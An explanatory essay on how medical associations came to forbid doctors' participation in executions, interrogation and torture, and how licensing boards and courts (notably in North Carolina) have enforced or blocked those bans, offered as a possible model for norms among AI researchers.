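# Medical Bans on Taking Part in Executions and Torture as a Model for AI Research

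## What do the medical rules forbid, and who can punish a doctor who breaks them?

Medical associations in the United States and elsewhere consider it unethical for a doctor to help carry out an execution, interrogate a prisoner or take any part in torture. Executions and interrogations are often lawful, so the associations have barred their own profession from some lawful work. Some people who fear the consequences of building superintelligence, an AI system that would exceed humans at nearly all intellectual work, want AI researchers to adopt a similar ban on building it. How well medicine serves as a model depends first on what its rules cover and what can happen to a doctor who breaks them.

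The American Medical Association (AMA) and the World Medical Association (WMA) wrote the best-known of these rules. The AMA is the largest association of doctors in the United States, and membership is voluntary. Its Code of Medical Ethics consists of numbered Opinions, each on one subject. The WMA is a federation of national associations. It issues declarations and resolutions and expects those associations to pass them on to doctors in their countries.

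### Executions

The AMA's *9.7.3 Capital Punishment* counts a doctor as taking part in an execution if the doctor does anything that would directly cause the prisoner's death, would assist or supervise someone else in causing it or add to their ability to do so, or could automatically cause the execution to go ahead.

That wording is already broad, and the AMA adds a long list of examples. A doctor may not prescribe, prepare or give the drugs, or supervise the person who gives them. Nor may a doctor choose the injection site, start the intravenous line, test the injection device, watch the heart monitor (even from another room), give the team technical advice, or even attend the execution in a professional capacity.

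Some psychiatric work could "automatically" cause an execution, because American law does not let a state execute a prisoner who is too mentally ill to understand the punishment. A psychiatrist who declares such a prisoner competent, or treats the illness until the prisoner becomes competent, removes that legal barrier. The AMA lets a doctor testify about the diagnosis but leaves the decision on competence to a judge or hearing officer. It also forbids treatment meant to restore competence unless the state has already commuted the sentence. A doctor may still treat a prisoner whose psychosis is causing extreme suffering, but the same drug can both relieve suffering and restore competence, and it is hard to see how a prison psychiatrist would keep the two apart in practice.

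Other cases also depend on purpose. A doctor may not give a tranquilliser as part of the execution procedure, but may give one to a prisoner who freely asks for it to ease the fear of waiting. A doctor may also watch an execution as a private person, for instance because the prisoner wants someone familiar there.

A doctor may certify a prisoner's death but may not determine it. Human Rights Watch's *Medical Responses to Physician Participation in Executions* gives the AMA's definitions of the two. Determining death includes monitoring the prisoner during the execution and fixing the moment of death, while certifying it means confirming the death after another person has pronounced it. The distinction matters because a doctor who checks for a heartbeat and hears one is telling the team that it needs to give more of the drug.

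The rules don't require a doctor to oppose the death penalty. The AMA calls a view on capital punishment "the personal moral decision of the individual", and a doctor can vote for executions and argue for them in public while remaining in good standing. The WMA's *Resolution on Prohibition of Physician Participation in Capital Punishment* (2018) also lets doctors hold their own views as citizens. Unlike the AMA's rules, it has no list of permitted acts, and it forbids taking part "in any way, or during any step of the execution process", including planning executions and training the people who perform them. Both associations base the ban on the doctor's role in healing and preserving life. A doctor who thinks some murderers deserve to die can accept that argument, so the ban is much easier to agree on than a position against capital punishment would be.

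### How a lethal injection works

The procedure helps explain the AMA's list. *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions* (Alper, 2009) describes the three-drug sequence that nearly all American states with lethal injection then used. The first drug anaesthetises the prisoner, the second paralyses the muscles, and the third, potassium chloride, stops the heart. If the anaesthetic fails, the prisoner suffocates while awake and feels the potassium chloride burn, but cannot move or cry out because of the paralysing drug. States generally accept that such an execution would be unconstitutionally cruel, but their lawyers dispute how likely it is to happen.

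The drugs are given through a line into a vein. Some prisoners' veins are too damaged for an ordinary line, so they need a central line, a tube that runs into one of the body's large veins, often through the groin. Placing one almost always takes a doctor. Alper mentions an execution in Georgia at which the nurses could not find a usable vein and a doctor put in a central line. After the anaesthetic is given, someone has to judge whether the prisoner is unconscious, and keep checking after the paralysing drug has removed the outward signs. Anaesthetists train for years to do this. Few states, if any, had a doctor doing it in 2009, though prisoners' lawyers were telling courts that the three-drug method was not safe without one.

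Ohio switched in late 2009 to a single large dose of anaesthetic, and other states later did the same. Using a single drug removes the danger of the prisoner waking up paralysed, but not the difficulty of getting a needle into a vein.

The AMA forbids the tasks that most need medical training, which are finding the vein and watching over the anaesthetic. Small tasks matter too, because they can lead to larger ones. Alper retells a story from interviews that the surgeon Atul Gawande published in 2006, about a doctor who agreed to attend an execution just to watch the heart monitor. Things went wrong, and the doctor was soon placing the intravenous lines. A rule that permitted monitoring and banned only the injection would probably have failed.

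### Interrogation and torture

The AMA's rule on interrogation forbids less. *9.7.4 Physician Participation in Interrogation* (AMA, 2022) bars doctors from conducting an interrogation or directly taking part in one. The ban covers ordinary police questioning as well as questioning by soldiers and intelligence officers, even when it is gentle. The AMA's reason is that a doctor who also acts as an interrogator no longer looks like a healer, which gives patients less reason to trust that doctor or any other. American Medical News (2006) reported that the AMA adopted the rule in June 2006, a month after the American Psychiatric Association adopted a similar one.

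The AMA also forbids doctors to monitor an interrogation with the intention of stepping in, which it treats as direct participation. This is surprising, since a doctor who stands by to stop abuse looks like a safeguard. A decent argument for the rule is that interrogators who know a doctor will tell them when to stop have less reason to stop by themselves.

The AMA still allows doctors to examine detainees in order to treat them, provided they tell the detainee who else can read the medical record and never make treatment depend on cooperation. Doctors may also help design interrogation methods for general training, so long as the methods are humane and neither threaten nor cause injury or mental suffering. The AMA reasons that a role serving the public is easier to justify the further removed the doctor is from any particular detainee. A doctor who has reason to believe that an interrogation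 is coercive must report it. If the authorities know about it and do nothing, the doctor must go to an independent body with the power to investigate.

The AMA's *9.7.5 Torture* (2022) allows no such balancing. It requires doctors to oppose torture and to take no part in it for any reason. Taking part includes supplying or withholding services, substances or knowledge to make torture easier. A doctor may not be present when anyone uses or threatens torture. Doctors may treat prisoners for the prisoners' own good, but they may not check whether a prisoner is fit enough for torture to begin or continue. The AMA's definition also includes "cruel, inhumane, and degrading" treatment of people in detention, so a doctor may still be forbidden to assist with a technique that a government lawyer has concluded is not legally torture.

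The older international rule, the WMA's *Declaration of Tokyo* (1975, last revised in 2016), forbids doctors to tolerate, condone or take part in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading procedures, whatever the victim has done and even in war. Doctors may not provide premises, instruments, substances or knowledge for such acts, or weaken a victim's ability to resist them. They must report abuses, with the victim's consent if possible. They may not force-feed a prisoner on hunger strike who understands the consequences of refusing food, and a second, independent doctor should confirm this understanding.

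The WMA says that doctors must not use medical knowledge, or health information about particular people, to aid the interrogation of those people, "legal or illegal". This is stricter in tone than the AMA's rule, but a doctor could probably obey both, because the WMA's sentence covers the individuals being questioned and the AMA's permission covers general training.

The WMA also promises to support doctors who refuse, and their families, against threats and reprisals, and it calls on national associations and fellow doctors to do the same. A prison or army doctor who wants to refuse can at least point to a rule that the whole profession has adopted, which is much easier than raising a personal moral objection with a commanding officer.

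### Who holds which penalty

The mildest penalty is the disapproval of colleagues. Other doctors can stop referring patients to a doctor who breaks the rules, pass that doctor over for a job or keep their distance. No institution controls this, and it requires no hearing. But colleagues have to know who took part, and many states have secrecy laws that hide the identity of the people who carry out executions. Disapproval can affect even a doctor who disagrees with it. Another of the doctors Gawande interviewed had no moral qualms about the work but worried about being publicly exposed as an executioner.

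The most a professional association can do is expel a member. The AMA's rules on executions, interrogation and torture are in its *Opinions on Professional Self-Regulation* (2016), and the chapter's opening note describes them as ethics guidance that is not intended to make "rules of law". Alper points out that expulsion from the AMA does not affect a doctor's right to practise, and neither does expulsion from a state medical association.

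The AMA also cannot expel a doctor who never joined, and a typical mid-career anaesthetist is not a member. In 2008 only about 20 percent of American doctors belonged, and the AMA's chief executive complained that the rest either did not understand its work or did not value it. By the end of 2024 the share had slipped to 18.7 percent, or 290,796 of 1,553,690 doctors and medical students (AMA 2025). Students and doctors in training raise that figure because they join at far higher rates than older doctors. Without those two groups, the share is about 12 percent, including retired doctors, and among established doctors aged 40 to 64 it is about 11 percent. Membership passed 300,000 in 2025, according to the AMA's *2025 Annual Report*, but much of the growth came from cheaper group and sponsored memberships.

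Board certification is worth more. Private specialty boards, such as the one for anaesthesiology, award it to doctors who have trained in the field and passed the board's examinations. These boards are separate from the state medical boards that issue licences. A specialty board can withdraw its certificate from a doctor who breaks its rules. Hospitals often require certification before they let a specialist work there, so a doctor who loses it may also lose a post and a good part of their income. The doctor can still legally see patients wherever an employer, or the patients themselves, will accept someone without a certificate.

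A state medical board, a public body created by the legislature, grants a doctor's licence and can suspend or revoke it. Practising medicine in the state without a licence is illegal, even if a sympathetic hospital is willing to hire the doctor. Losing the licence is therefore the only one of these professional penalties that can end a career outright, which is why opponents of medical involvement in executions have taken their complaints to licensing boards.

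The boards, however, enforce state law, so breaking the AMA's code is professional misconduct in the legal sense only if the state's own rules make it so. Alper reviewed the statutes and regulations of all 50 states in 2009 and found that only seven of the 35 with a death penalty referred to the AMA's code. Some of those references were weak. Tennessee adopted the code except where it conflicted with state law, and Maryland allowed its board to consider the AMA's principles but didn't require it to follow them. Many other states had a general clause against departing from the accepted practice or ethics of the profession. Alper doubts that such a clause would cover a doctor who takes part in an execution, since the prevailing practice is for doctors to be present. Courts that have considered the question have mostly sided with the state, and some legislatures have passed safe-harbour laws,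 which stop a board from disciplining people who help carry out executions.

Prosecutors and courts, not the medical profession, decide whether a doctor faces criminal punishment. A doctor who helps with a lawful execution commits no crime and so cannot be prosecuted. Torture is a crime, and the WMA's 1997 Declaration of Hamburg urges national associations to ensure that doctors complicit in it are held legally accountable. This is difficult because the prosecutor usually works for the same government that employed the torturers.

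## How did medicine come to treat these acts as unprofessional?

The standard account begins at Nuremberg, where, unusually, the prosecutors did not work for the government that had employed the accused. On 9 December 1946, an American military tribunal began trying 23 leading German doctors and administrators for war crimes and crimes against humanity, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Doctors Trial*. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, a history of research ethics, reports that the tribunal convicted sixteen of them. The verdict included ten rules for experiments on people, which became the Nuremberg Code.

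The code covers research, so it doesn't help a prison doctor whose warden asks for a heartbeat check during an execution. A foreign army punished the doctors, so German medical societies never had to judge their own members, and for decades they mostly avoided doing so. Seidelman (1995), a professor of family medicine in Toronto, attacked the belief that a few demonic doctors committed the crimes in isolation from ordinary German medicine. Doctors founded the WMA in 1947 largely in response to those crimes, yet Seidelman found that its leaders had included men once associated with the SS.

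The German Neurological Society appointed five new honorary members in 1982, all of whom had belonged to the SS or the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary forces. *Historical review*, a study of the society's honours, also reports that colleagues in those decades accused doctors who raised the profession's Nazi past of fouling their own nest. The stigma in German medicine therefore fell on the people who wanted to talk about the crimes.

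The World Medical Association's Declaration of Geneva (1948) was a modern version of the Hippocratic Oath, the ancient Greek pledge that doctors still treat as the root of their ethics. Doctors promised not to use medical knowledge "contrary to the laws of humanity", but this was too general for an army doctor to work out which orders to refuse.

### Northern Ireland and the Declaration of Tokyo

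The Declaration of Tokyo set a more specific rule after a more recent scandal. In *Forty years of the Declaration of Tokyo*, Sheather (2015) traces its deeper origins to the Second World War and its more immediate origin to Northern Ireland, where doctors had become uneasy about their colleagues' part in interrogating suspected members of the Irish Republican Army. Sheather was ethics manager of the British Medical Association (BMA) when the paper was published.

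EBSCO's *Tokyo Declaration Forbids Medical Abuses and Torture* describes how an Irish doctor, P. A. Farrelly, and the BMA's secretary, Derek Stevenson, raised the subject at the WMA's 1974 congress. Their two associations then worked on a text together, so British doctors were helping to write a rule that British conduct had prompted. In the autumn of 1974 the United Nations was also considering a resolution that would have asked the World Health Organization to write guidelines on torture for doctors, and the WMA lobbied successfully for a major part in the work. The prospect of outside regulation gave the profession a good reason to write its own rules first.

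The 350 delegates in Tokyo approved the declaration on 10 October 1975. The BMA had wanted it to condemn governments that treat political opposition as mental illness, but the final text did not expressly mention such governments. The United States sent no delegation, and the AMA began to publicise the declaration only after rejoining the WMA in 1977.

The WMA's original text had six short articles. It did not require doctors to report abuse, and it had no sentence about using medical knowledge in interrogations. The WMA added both later.

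The United Nations adopted its own principles in 1982 and applied them to all health workers. Under a 1978 draft, health workers forced to break the principles would have been told to keep the harm to a minimum. WMA leaders worried about language that might excuse a police or military doctor present during torture. A doctor's best argument for staying in the room is that they can reduce the harm, and this argument came up again over executions.

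### A ban that came before the first injection

The US Supreme Court allowed executions to resume in 1976, and a Utah firing squad shot Gary Gilmore the next year. The public outcry created support for a method that looked gentler. Oklahoma adopted lethal injection, which used medical drugs and needles, in 1977, and Texas, Idaho and New Mexico soon followed. The legislators may not have been thinking about doctors. *Lethal Injection and Physicians*, an article on the conflict between state law and medical ethics, suggests that they meant only to replace older methods, though it notes that some critics suspect they wanted doctors there to make the killing look humane.

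In January 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *Ethics of Medical Participation in Capital Punishment by Intravenous Drug Injection* (Curran and Casscells, 1980), which warned about medical involvement in lethal injection. It considered the jobs that the new laws might give to medical staff, from ordering the drug to watching the prisoner die. Human Rights Watch calls the article a landmark and quotes its judgment that lethal injection was "a corruption and exploitation of the healing profession's role in society".

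The AMA passed its resolution later the same year. Like the present rule, it appealed to healing and was neutral on the death penalty itself. No state had yet executed anyone by injection. Oklahoma had scheduled the first for 1981 but commuted the sentence, and Texas carried out the first in 1982. This made the work much easier to ban, because no doctor's job or reputation yet depended on giving lethal injections.

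The resolution was also vague. It did not define participation, and it allowed a doctor to "make a determination or certification of death" in any situation where the law provided for it. Human Rights Watch retells press reports of the first execution by injection, that of Charles Brooks. Ralph Gray, the medical director of the Texas prison system, first checked that Brooks's veins would take the drugs. Five minutes into the injection, Gray listened to Brooks's heart, shook his head and said "A couple more minutes". A second doctor shone a torch into Brooks's eyes and asked whether the injection was complete. Checking the veins was hard to reconcile with the AMA's resolution, but the two doctors could have said that the rest of what they did was only determining death.

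The WMA repeated the ban in 1981, followed by the American Nurses Association in 1983, the American College of Physicians (ACP, the association of specialists in internal medicine) in 1984 and the American Public Health Association in 1985. Extending the ban to nurses closed a gap, because a prison that cannot find a doctor may ask a nurse. The additional bans also gave later campaigners a long list of bodies to cite. But anesthesiologists, whose skills are the most needed for lethal injection, were slow to join. A court brief posted by SCOTUSblog (2016) dates the American Society of Anesthesiologists' statement to October 2006, more than 25 years after the AMA's.

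### Charles Walker and the list of acts

Illinois executed Charles Walker by injection on 12 September 1990. Medical organisations had asked the governor not to use doctors, but three took part. They put in the intravenous line, monitored the procedure and pronounced Walker dead. A judge had granted them anonymity.

Human Rights Watch's *Breach of Trust* (1994) explains why Illinois was so insistent on having trained people do the medical tasks in executions. Prisoners' lawyers were arguing that lethal injection was unconstitutionally cruel, and the state attorney general's office thought untrained staff would strengthen that argument. Ron Shansky, the prison system's medical director, whose contract exempted him from executions, refused to answer questions about drugs and doses. A new director of corrections later insisted on removing the exemption, and Shansky eventually left the post.

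In 1991 Illinois passed a law that required at least two doctors at every lethal injection, hid their names and allowed the state to pay them in cash. In 1992, after protests from medical associations, the legislature dropped the requirement that doctors witness executions, but it kept their names secret and still had doctors pronounce death.

The Walker case showed that the ban was weak because nobody had defined what it prohibited. In 1991 the ACP sponsored a resolution asking the AMA's ethics council to define participation, and the AMA's House of Delegates, its legislature, gave the council ten acts to consider. The council's 1992 report addressed seven. The council postponed two questions about psychiatrists until it had consulted the American Psychiatric Association, and it gave no detailed guidance on taking organs from executed prisoners.

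The council described its report as reaffirming the 1980 position, but it also stopped allowing doctors to determine death at an execution, and let them only certify it. A 1989 execution in Alabama shows why. The first charge from the electric chair failed to kill Horace Dunkins. Two doctors examined him, found a strong heartbeat and told an official that he was alive. The doctors went back to the witness room, and the generator started again.

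This list probably had more effect than earlier appeals to healing. Before 1992, a doctor who watched the heart monitor could sincerely believe that this was not "participating" in an execution. The published list contradicted that belief and gave anyone drafting a complaint or a law specific wording to copy.

Medical groups soon won a concession from the federal government. In 1992 the Justice Department proposed rules that would have required a doctor to attend federal executions and pronounce death. The AMA, the ACP, the nurses' association and several others objected, and early in 1993 the department dropped both requirements. It did not ban doctors from taking part, saying it might still need them, but it confirmed that medical staff could decline on ethical grounds. The AMA's neutrality on the death penalty helped largely because it let the department give way on this without conceding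 anything about the punishment itself.

### "Breach of Trust"

The four organisations behind *Breach of Trust* relied on the same neutrality. Human Rights Watch and the National Coalition to Abolish the Death Penalty opposed all executions, while the ACP and Physicians for Human Rights then had no position. They agreed that the report would not take one either, and a senior vice-president of the AMA wrote the foreword. (Physicians for Human Rights has since come out against the death penalty in all cases.)

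The report compared the ban with state law. Of the 36 states with a death penalty, 28 required a doctor to be present and 23 required one to determine or pronounce death. The prisons' internal rules often went further than the statutes. Oklahoma's law "invited" a doctor, but its prison procedures had the doctor inspect the catheter and make sure fluid would flow into the vein.

Only ten of the medical societies in those 36 states had a written policy against taking part, although another eighteen said they would defer to the AMA. Twelve said they would punish a member for taking part. The AMA had written to every licensing board in 1991 to call participation a serious ethical violation, but the four organisations knew of no board that had acted. Human Rights Watch and its partners recommended that states write the AMA's list into law and stop passing anonymity clauses, and that boards discipline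 doctors who took part.

*Breach of Trust* exposed the practice, but the doctors who helped to kill Walker stayed anonymous. Robeznieks (2004), in *In the execution chamber*, later reported that Arthur Zitrin, a retired psychiatrist and an opponent of the death penalty, was trying to identify execution doctors so that boards could take away their licences. One of these doctors, Hothur Rao of Georgia, had stopped monitoring executions about six months earlier, and told Robeznieks that "There was just too much harassment". The ethical argument had not persuaded Rao, who had no objection to executing unrepentant murderers, but exposure had changed his behaviour.

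Kenneth Baum, a doctor and lawyer, objected that reasonable people disagree about whether doctors should take part, and that it was wrong for one doctor to "hunt down" others over it. His complaint about the method is fair, but by then the AMA had told doctors for 24 years that the question was settled.

### The AMA's reasons, as it gave them to the Supreme Court

The AMA explained its reasoning in a brief to the US Supreme Court in *Bucklew v. Precythe*. Russell Bucklew, a prisoner in Missouri, had a rare disease that caused blood-filled tumours throughout his body, one of which partly blocked his airway. Bucklew argued that a lethal injection would make him choke on his own blood, and asked to die by gas instead. Missouri replied that he had to prove gas would be significantly less painful. Joel Zivot, the anaesthetist who had examined Bucklew, refused to compare the two methods because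 doing so would help the state to kill a patient.

The AMA supported neither side but said Zivot was right. Sutton (2019), in *Bucklew v. Precythe*, points out that the AMA's rule does not explicitly forbid such testimony, so the AMA's ethics council had to infer the ban. The brief gave three reasons for keeping doctors out.

The first reason was tradition. The Hippocratic Oath forbids doctors to give anyone a lethal drug and adds "nor will I advise such a plan", which fits Zivot's position fairly well.

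The brief also argued that a doctor must be loyal to the patient alone. It said that governments have often recruited doctors for their own purposes, citing Nazi Germany and the Soviet psychiatrists who locked up dissidents. Patients who suspect that their doctor also works for the government may avoid treatment or withhold information, though this is hard to test while the states keep the names of execution doctors secret.

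The last argument was that doctors make executions look painless and scientific when they are neither. Henry, in *AMA to Supreme Court*, quotes the brief's claim that this delusion "cheapens life and makes its extinction easier". This argument weakens the AMA's neutrality. If doctors make executions easier for the public to accept, a supporter of the death penalty could reasonably see removing them as taking a side.

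In April 2019 the court ruled five to four against Bucklew because he had not shown that gas would be significantly less painful. The ruling did not mention the AMA's brief. The ban did harm in this case, since it kept the prisoner's own medical expert from supplying the comparison that the court demanded. In Fordham Law News' *Physician Participation in Lethal Injection* (2019), the law professor Deborah Denno argued that the court's test may well need medical experts. She added that doctors had taken part in executions for more than a century and that the AMA glossed over this history.

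### How old is the norm?

Denno's history is right, but the AMA's appeal to tradition also has some basis. In 1888, almost ninety years before Oklahoma's law, a New York commission looking for a replacement for hanging considered injecting prisoners with prussic acid. According to Invention & Technology's *Inventing Electrocution*, it dropped the idea because doctors objected to using hypodermic needles for a purpose contrary to the Hippocratic Oath.

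The commission chose electricity, and doctors helped make it work. A committee under Frederick Peterson, a physician, killed some two dozen dogs with electric current and recommended using a chair. At the first electrocution, in 1890, the warden asked the doctors how long to leave the current on, and Carlos MacDonald answered twenty seconds. Another doctor had it switched off after seventeen, then saw that the prisoner was alive and shouted for it to be turned back on. MacDonald's *The Infliction of the Death Penalty by Means of Electricity* (1892) described seven electrocutions in a medical journal, under his name and academic titles. A century later, the doctors who executed Walker needed a judge to keep their identities secret.

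For most of its long history, medical help with executions consisted of designing methods, chiefly to spare the prisoner unnecessary pain, according to Groner's *The Hippocratic Paradox*. The guillotine is the famous example. As late as 1950, the BMA saw no conflict between giving such advice and refusing to kill. *Death Penalty in Britain*, a newspaper report from that February archived on Papers Past, describes the BMA's memorandum to a royal commission. The memorandum said that no doctor should be asked to take part in an execution, but it also advised that gas was probably the best substitute for hanging and that an injected narcotic would be "speedy and merciful" if it proved practicable. The AMA's present rule forbids such technical advice.

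Doctors have therefore long been reluctant to kill with their own hands and instruments. The bans on advising on executions, monitoring them and pronouncing death mostly date from 1975 or later, as does the explicit rule on torture. The World Medical Association's president has called the Declaration of Tokyo the profession's first clear statement against doctors' involvement in torture.

Around 2000, many ordinary doctors still did not know about or agree with the newer ban on taking part in executions. Robeznieks cites a 2000 survey in which 43 percent of doctors approved of a doctor giving the lethal injection, and a 2001 survey in which only 3 percent knew that the AMA had a policy on the subject.

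## What happened when licensing boards were asked to punish execution doctors?

By 2009, the North Carolina Medical Board was the only American licensing board that had adopted a policy of disciplining doctors who help with executions. It announced the policy in January 2007, and within weeks the state had to call off an execution because no doctor would risk taking part. The prison department then sued the board and won.

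### The North Carolina Medical Board's threat

*North Carolina Dept. of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Bd* (2009), the state Supreme Court ruling that settled the dispute, traces it to a federal lawsuit in April 2006. A condemned prisoner argued that nobody qualified would be checking whether the anaesthetic had worked. The judge said that trained medical staff could solve this problem. The state then promised that a nurse and a doctor would watch a monitor showing the prisoner's level of consciousness. The judge accepted this plan and refused to block the execution, although the AMA forbids doctors to do such monitoring.

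In the same month, the medical board received a complaint that a doctor was about to take part in an execution. The board found the complaint groundless, but doctors kept asking what they were allowed to do. The board began drafting an answer in the second half of 2006.

In January 2007, the board declared that taking part in an execution departs from the ethics of the profession. North Carolina law allows the board to discipline doctors for such departures, with penalties ranging from a public reprimand to loss of the licence. The board adopted the AMA's list of forbidden acts except where it conflicted with state law. The AMA forbids doctors to attend in a professional capacity, but a 1909 statute requires the prison's "surgeon or physician" to be present at every execution, so the board promised not to punish a doctor merely for being there. A doctor who facilitated the execution by "any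 verbal or physical activity" might still face discipline.

On 25 January a state court halted all executions for a different reason. Prison officials had changed the execution procedure without approval from the governor and the Council of State, a group of senior elected officials. The governor and council approved a new procedure on 6 February. It required a doctor to monitor the prisoner's essential body functions and tell the warden about any sign of undue pain, even though the state's medical board had just threatened to punish doctors for doing so. If the doctor reported any such sign, the warden would stop the execution.

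The warden, Marvin Polk, asked doctors who worked for the prison system, as employees or contractors, whether they would take part. They all refused. Polk swore that he could not find one willing even to be present, although the board had promised not to punish doctors for being there. The doctors' caution is understandable, because a doctor who was present, saw that something was wrong and spoke up would have engaged in "verbal activity" and put their career at risk.

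On 6 March the prison department told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman on 9 March as ordered, and the court cancelled the execution date. The department sued the medical board the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*.

North Carolina executed 43 people between 1977 and 2006, and the AMA's ban was in force for most of that time. The board had not disciplined anyone, but a threat to doctors' licences stopped an execution in under seven weeks. The timing suggests that the threat mattered a great deal, though some of the judges who later heard the case pointed out that the only evidence for the doctors' motives was the warden's account, and that some doctors may have opposed the death penalty or disliked the new monitoring role.

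### The ruling of May 2009

The trial judge, Donald Stephens, sided with the prison department in the autumn of 2007. He ruled that the legislature wanted a doctor at executions to perform medical tasks, such as protecting the prisoner from unnecessary pain. In the same order, he declared that an execution is not a medical procedure. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but the state needed the first to explain why a doctor had to act and the second to prevent the medical board from intervening.

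The state's Supreme Court upheld the result by four votes to three on 1 May 2009. Much of the argument was about the word "present" in the 1909 law. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the board's lawyer, Todd Brosius, said at the hearing that a child who answers "present" at roll call is only saying that they are there, and Justice Edward Brady asked what purpose a doctor would serve by sitting there "like a potted plant".

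Brady wrote the majority opinion. State law also allows the prisoner's lawyer and a member of the clergy to attend, and they presumably act in their professional roles while there. Brady found it illogical that only the doctor should have to attend without doing any professional work. He also reasoned that the legislature could not have wanted the doctor there only to certify the death, since doctors routinely certify deaths they did not witness. The majority concluded that the legislature must have wanted the doctor to provide some kind of medical help.

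The rest of the argument was that the legislature had created the medical board and given it all its powers. Brady wrote that letting the board punish doctors for taking part in executions would raise "the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly". The board could still discipline an execution doctor on other grounds, but not for participation alone.

Justice Robin Hudson, in a dissent that the chief justice and one other judge joined, argued that the legislature had let the board punish breaches of medical ethics, including those committed outside medical practice. Hudson also argued that the board had used this power carefully, exempting what the 1909 law plainly required. Hudson blamed the prison department for the conflict, because it had promised the federal judge that a doctor would take an active part and then written that promise into its procedure.

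Hudson also thought the case had come too early, since the board had not yet charged anyone. She doubted that the ruling would produce a willing doctor, because the AMA's rule would remain in effect. The legislature could itself remove executions from the board's authority, and bills to do so were already before it.

Hudson's account of the board's statement seems more accurate than the majority's. Brady wrote that the board was "completely prohibiting" participation that the law required, but the board had explicitly exempted whatever the statute required. Still, it is hard to dispute the majority's principle that a licensing board, as part of the government, can't forbid what the legislature has clearly ordered. Hudson didn't dispute it, and the two sides disagreed only about whether the legislature had ordered anything more than attendance.

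In 2013, the North Carolina General Assembly barred state boards from disciplining doctors, nurses, pharmacists or other licensed health workers for helping with an execution. It added the ban to *Article 19*, the part of state law that governs executions. Even if Hudson had persuaded one more colleague, the board's policy would probably have lasted only four more years.

The AMA had supported the board in court. Its president, Nancy Nielsen, said the association was troubled that the court apparently thought judges could set ethical rules for doctors, according to American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009). Nielsen had a point about one passage, in which the majority declared that watching for signs of pain fits a doctor's oath to "do no harm". But the ruling only limited what a public body could punish. The AMA kept its rule and could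 still expel a member who broke it.

The law professor Deborah Denno told American Medical News that the decision could further discourage other medical boards, most of which were already "very passive".

### Why North Carolina still has not executed anyone

North Carolina last executed a prisoner, Samuel Flippen, on 18 August 2006. The pause had lasted twenty years when NCCADP, a North Carolina campaign against the death penalty, issued the statement *More Than 100 Organizations, Leaders Call for NC to Remain Execution Free* (2026). Jones (2026) reported in *Failed TN execution draws attention to 122 people on Death Row* that 122 people were still on the state's death row in October 2026.

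Other lawsuits have kept executions on hold. In May 2009 the University of North Carolina's School of Government explained that three disputes had been delaying them. The US Supreme Court had largely settled the first, over whether lethal injection was unconstitutionally cruel, by upholding Kentucky's similar procedure in 2008. The ruling against the medical board had largely settled the second, over doctors' involvement. In the third, prisoners were still arguing that the governor and the Council of State had not properly approved the new procedure.

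Later that year the legislature passed the Racial Justice Act, which let prisoners challenge their death sentences as racially biased. It repealed the act in 2013, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that prisoners who had filed claims before the repeal could still have them heard. More than 100 of those claims were pending in October 2025, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet. The attorney general's office told legislators that court orders from 2014 and 2019 prevent the state from scheduling any execution until the courts resolve the disputes over racial bias and the injection procedure.

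Meanwhile, North Carolina legislators have tried to make executions less dependent on doctors. In 2015 they dropped the rule that only a licensed doctor could oversee an execution, but executions did not resume. In October 2025 the governor signed Iryna's Law, which keeps lethal injection as the usual method but removes a ban on electrocution and lethal gas. If injection is unavailable or a court finds it unconstitutional, prison officials must use a method another state has adopted.

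The Assembly reported that the law's supporters hoped to avoid both the legal battles over medical staff and the rising cost of the drugs. Matthew Robinson, who studies the state's death penalty at Appalachian State University, told Elon News Network (2025) that legislators saw alternative methods as a way to restart executions. A firing squad needs no intravenous line or anaesthetic, so a doctor's refusal would matter much less.

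Iryna's Law also speeds up appeals. It requires courts to schedule hearings in the older capital cases by 1 December 2026 and hold them by 1 December 2027. In *Rushed to Judgment*, Murphy (2026) calculated that the seven justices of the state's Supreme Court would have just under six days for each of the 122 cases if they had to decide them all in time. According to NCCADP, three hearings were scheduled for June 2026 in the state capital's county. Executions may eventually resume, but the new deadlines do not resolve the racial-bias claims, and lawyers told The Assembly not to expect an execution soon.

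The medical board's threat therefore accounts for only a small part of the pause. It stopped Holman's execution in March 2007 and remained an obstacle until May 2009 at the latest, while the dispute over the injection procedure was also under way. More than seventeen of the twenty years have come since the board lost. The delay may still have saved lives, because without it the state might have executed some prisoners before the Racial Justice Act gave them a new claim.

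### California and Georgia

Courts in two other states had already considered whether execution doctors could lose their licences. In both cases, doctors asked for the punishment, and no medical board supported them.

In the California case Alper describes, *Thorburn v. Department of Corrections*, a group of doctors asked the courts in 1996 to declare that colleagues who took part in executions should lose their licences under state law. The Court of Appeal ruled against them in 1998. California's penal code appeared to authorise doctors to take part, so the judges thought the legislature could not have meant to expose them to discipline for doing so. The majority in the North Carolina case used much the same reasoning in 2009.

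In 2005 Arthur Zitrin, the retired psychiatrist who was trying to identify execution doctors, asked Georgia's medical board to investigate doctors who helped with the state's lethal injections. The board refused, so Zitrin and several other doctors sued to make it act. At one hearing, the trial judge said the AMA was just a membership organisation, guessed that fewer than half of Georgia's doctors belonged to it, and asked why its opinion should become part of Georgia law.

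The judge dismissed the case, and Georgia's Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in 2007. The appeal judges noted that the board's position guaranteed no doctor in the state would face disciplinary proceedings for taking part in an execution. American Medical News reported that the state's Supreme Court ended the matter in January 2008 by ruling that the doctors lacked standing, the legal right to bring the complaint.

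The Georgia and North Carolina cases leave campaigners in a poor position. Alper considers it quite clear that courts will not review a board's decision not to discipline a doctor, so nobody can force a reluctant board to act. When North Carolina's board wanted to act, the state took it to court and won.

One complaint tested how broadly the AMA's ban on "participation" applied. Ernie Fletcher, Kentucky's governor in 2004, was a licensed doctor who had signed a prisoner's death warrant. Two doctors, a lawyer and a chaplain complained to the state's medical board that this broke the AMA's rules. The board unanimously dismissed the complaint because Fletcher had signed as governor, not as a doctor. This seems right, since otherwise any doctor elected governor would have to choose between the licence and a duty of the office. The complaint was also weak because it used a doctor's licence to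 attack a political decision.

### Alper's survey of the fifty states

Alper reviewed the law in all 50 states in 2009 and found that seven death-penalty states referred to the AMA's code. Ohio and Kentucky did so in their statutes, while Maryland, Mississippi, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Tennessee did so only in regulations that their medical boards had adopted.

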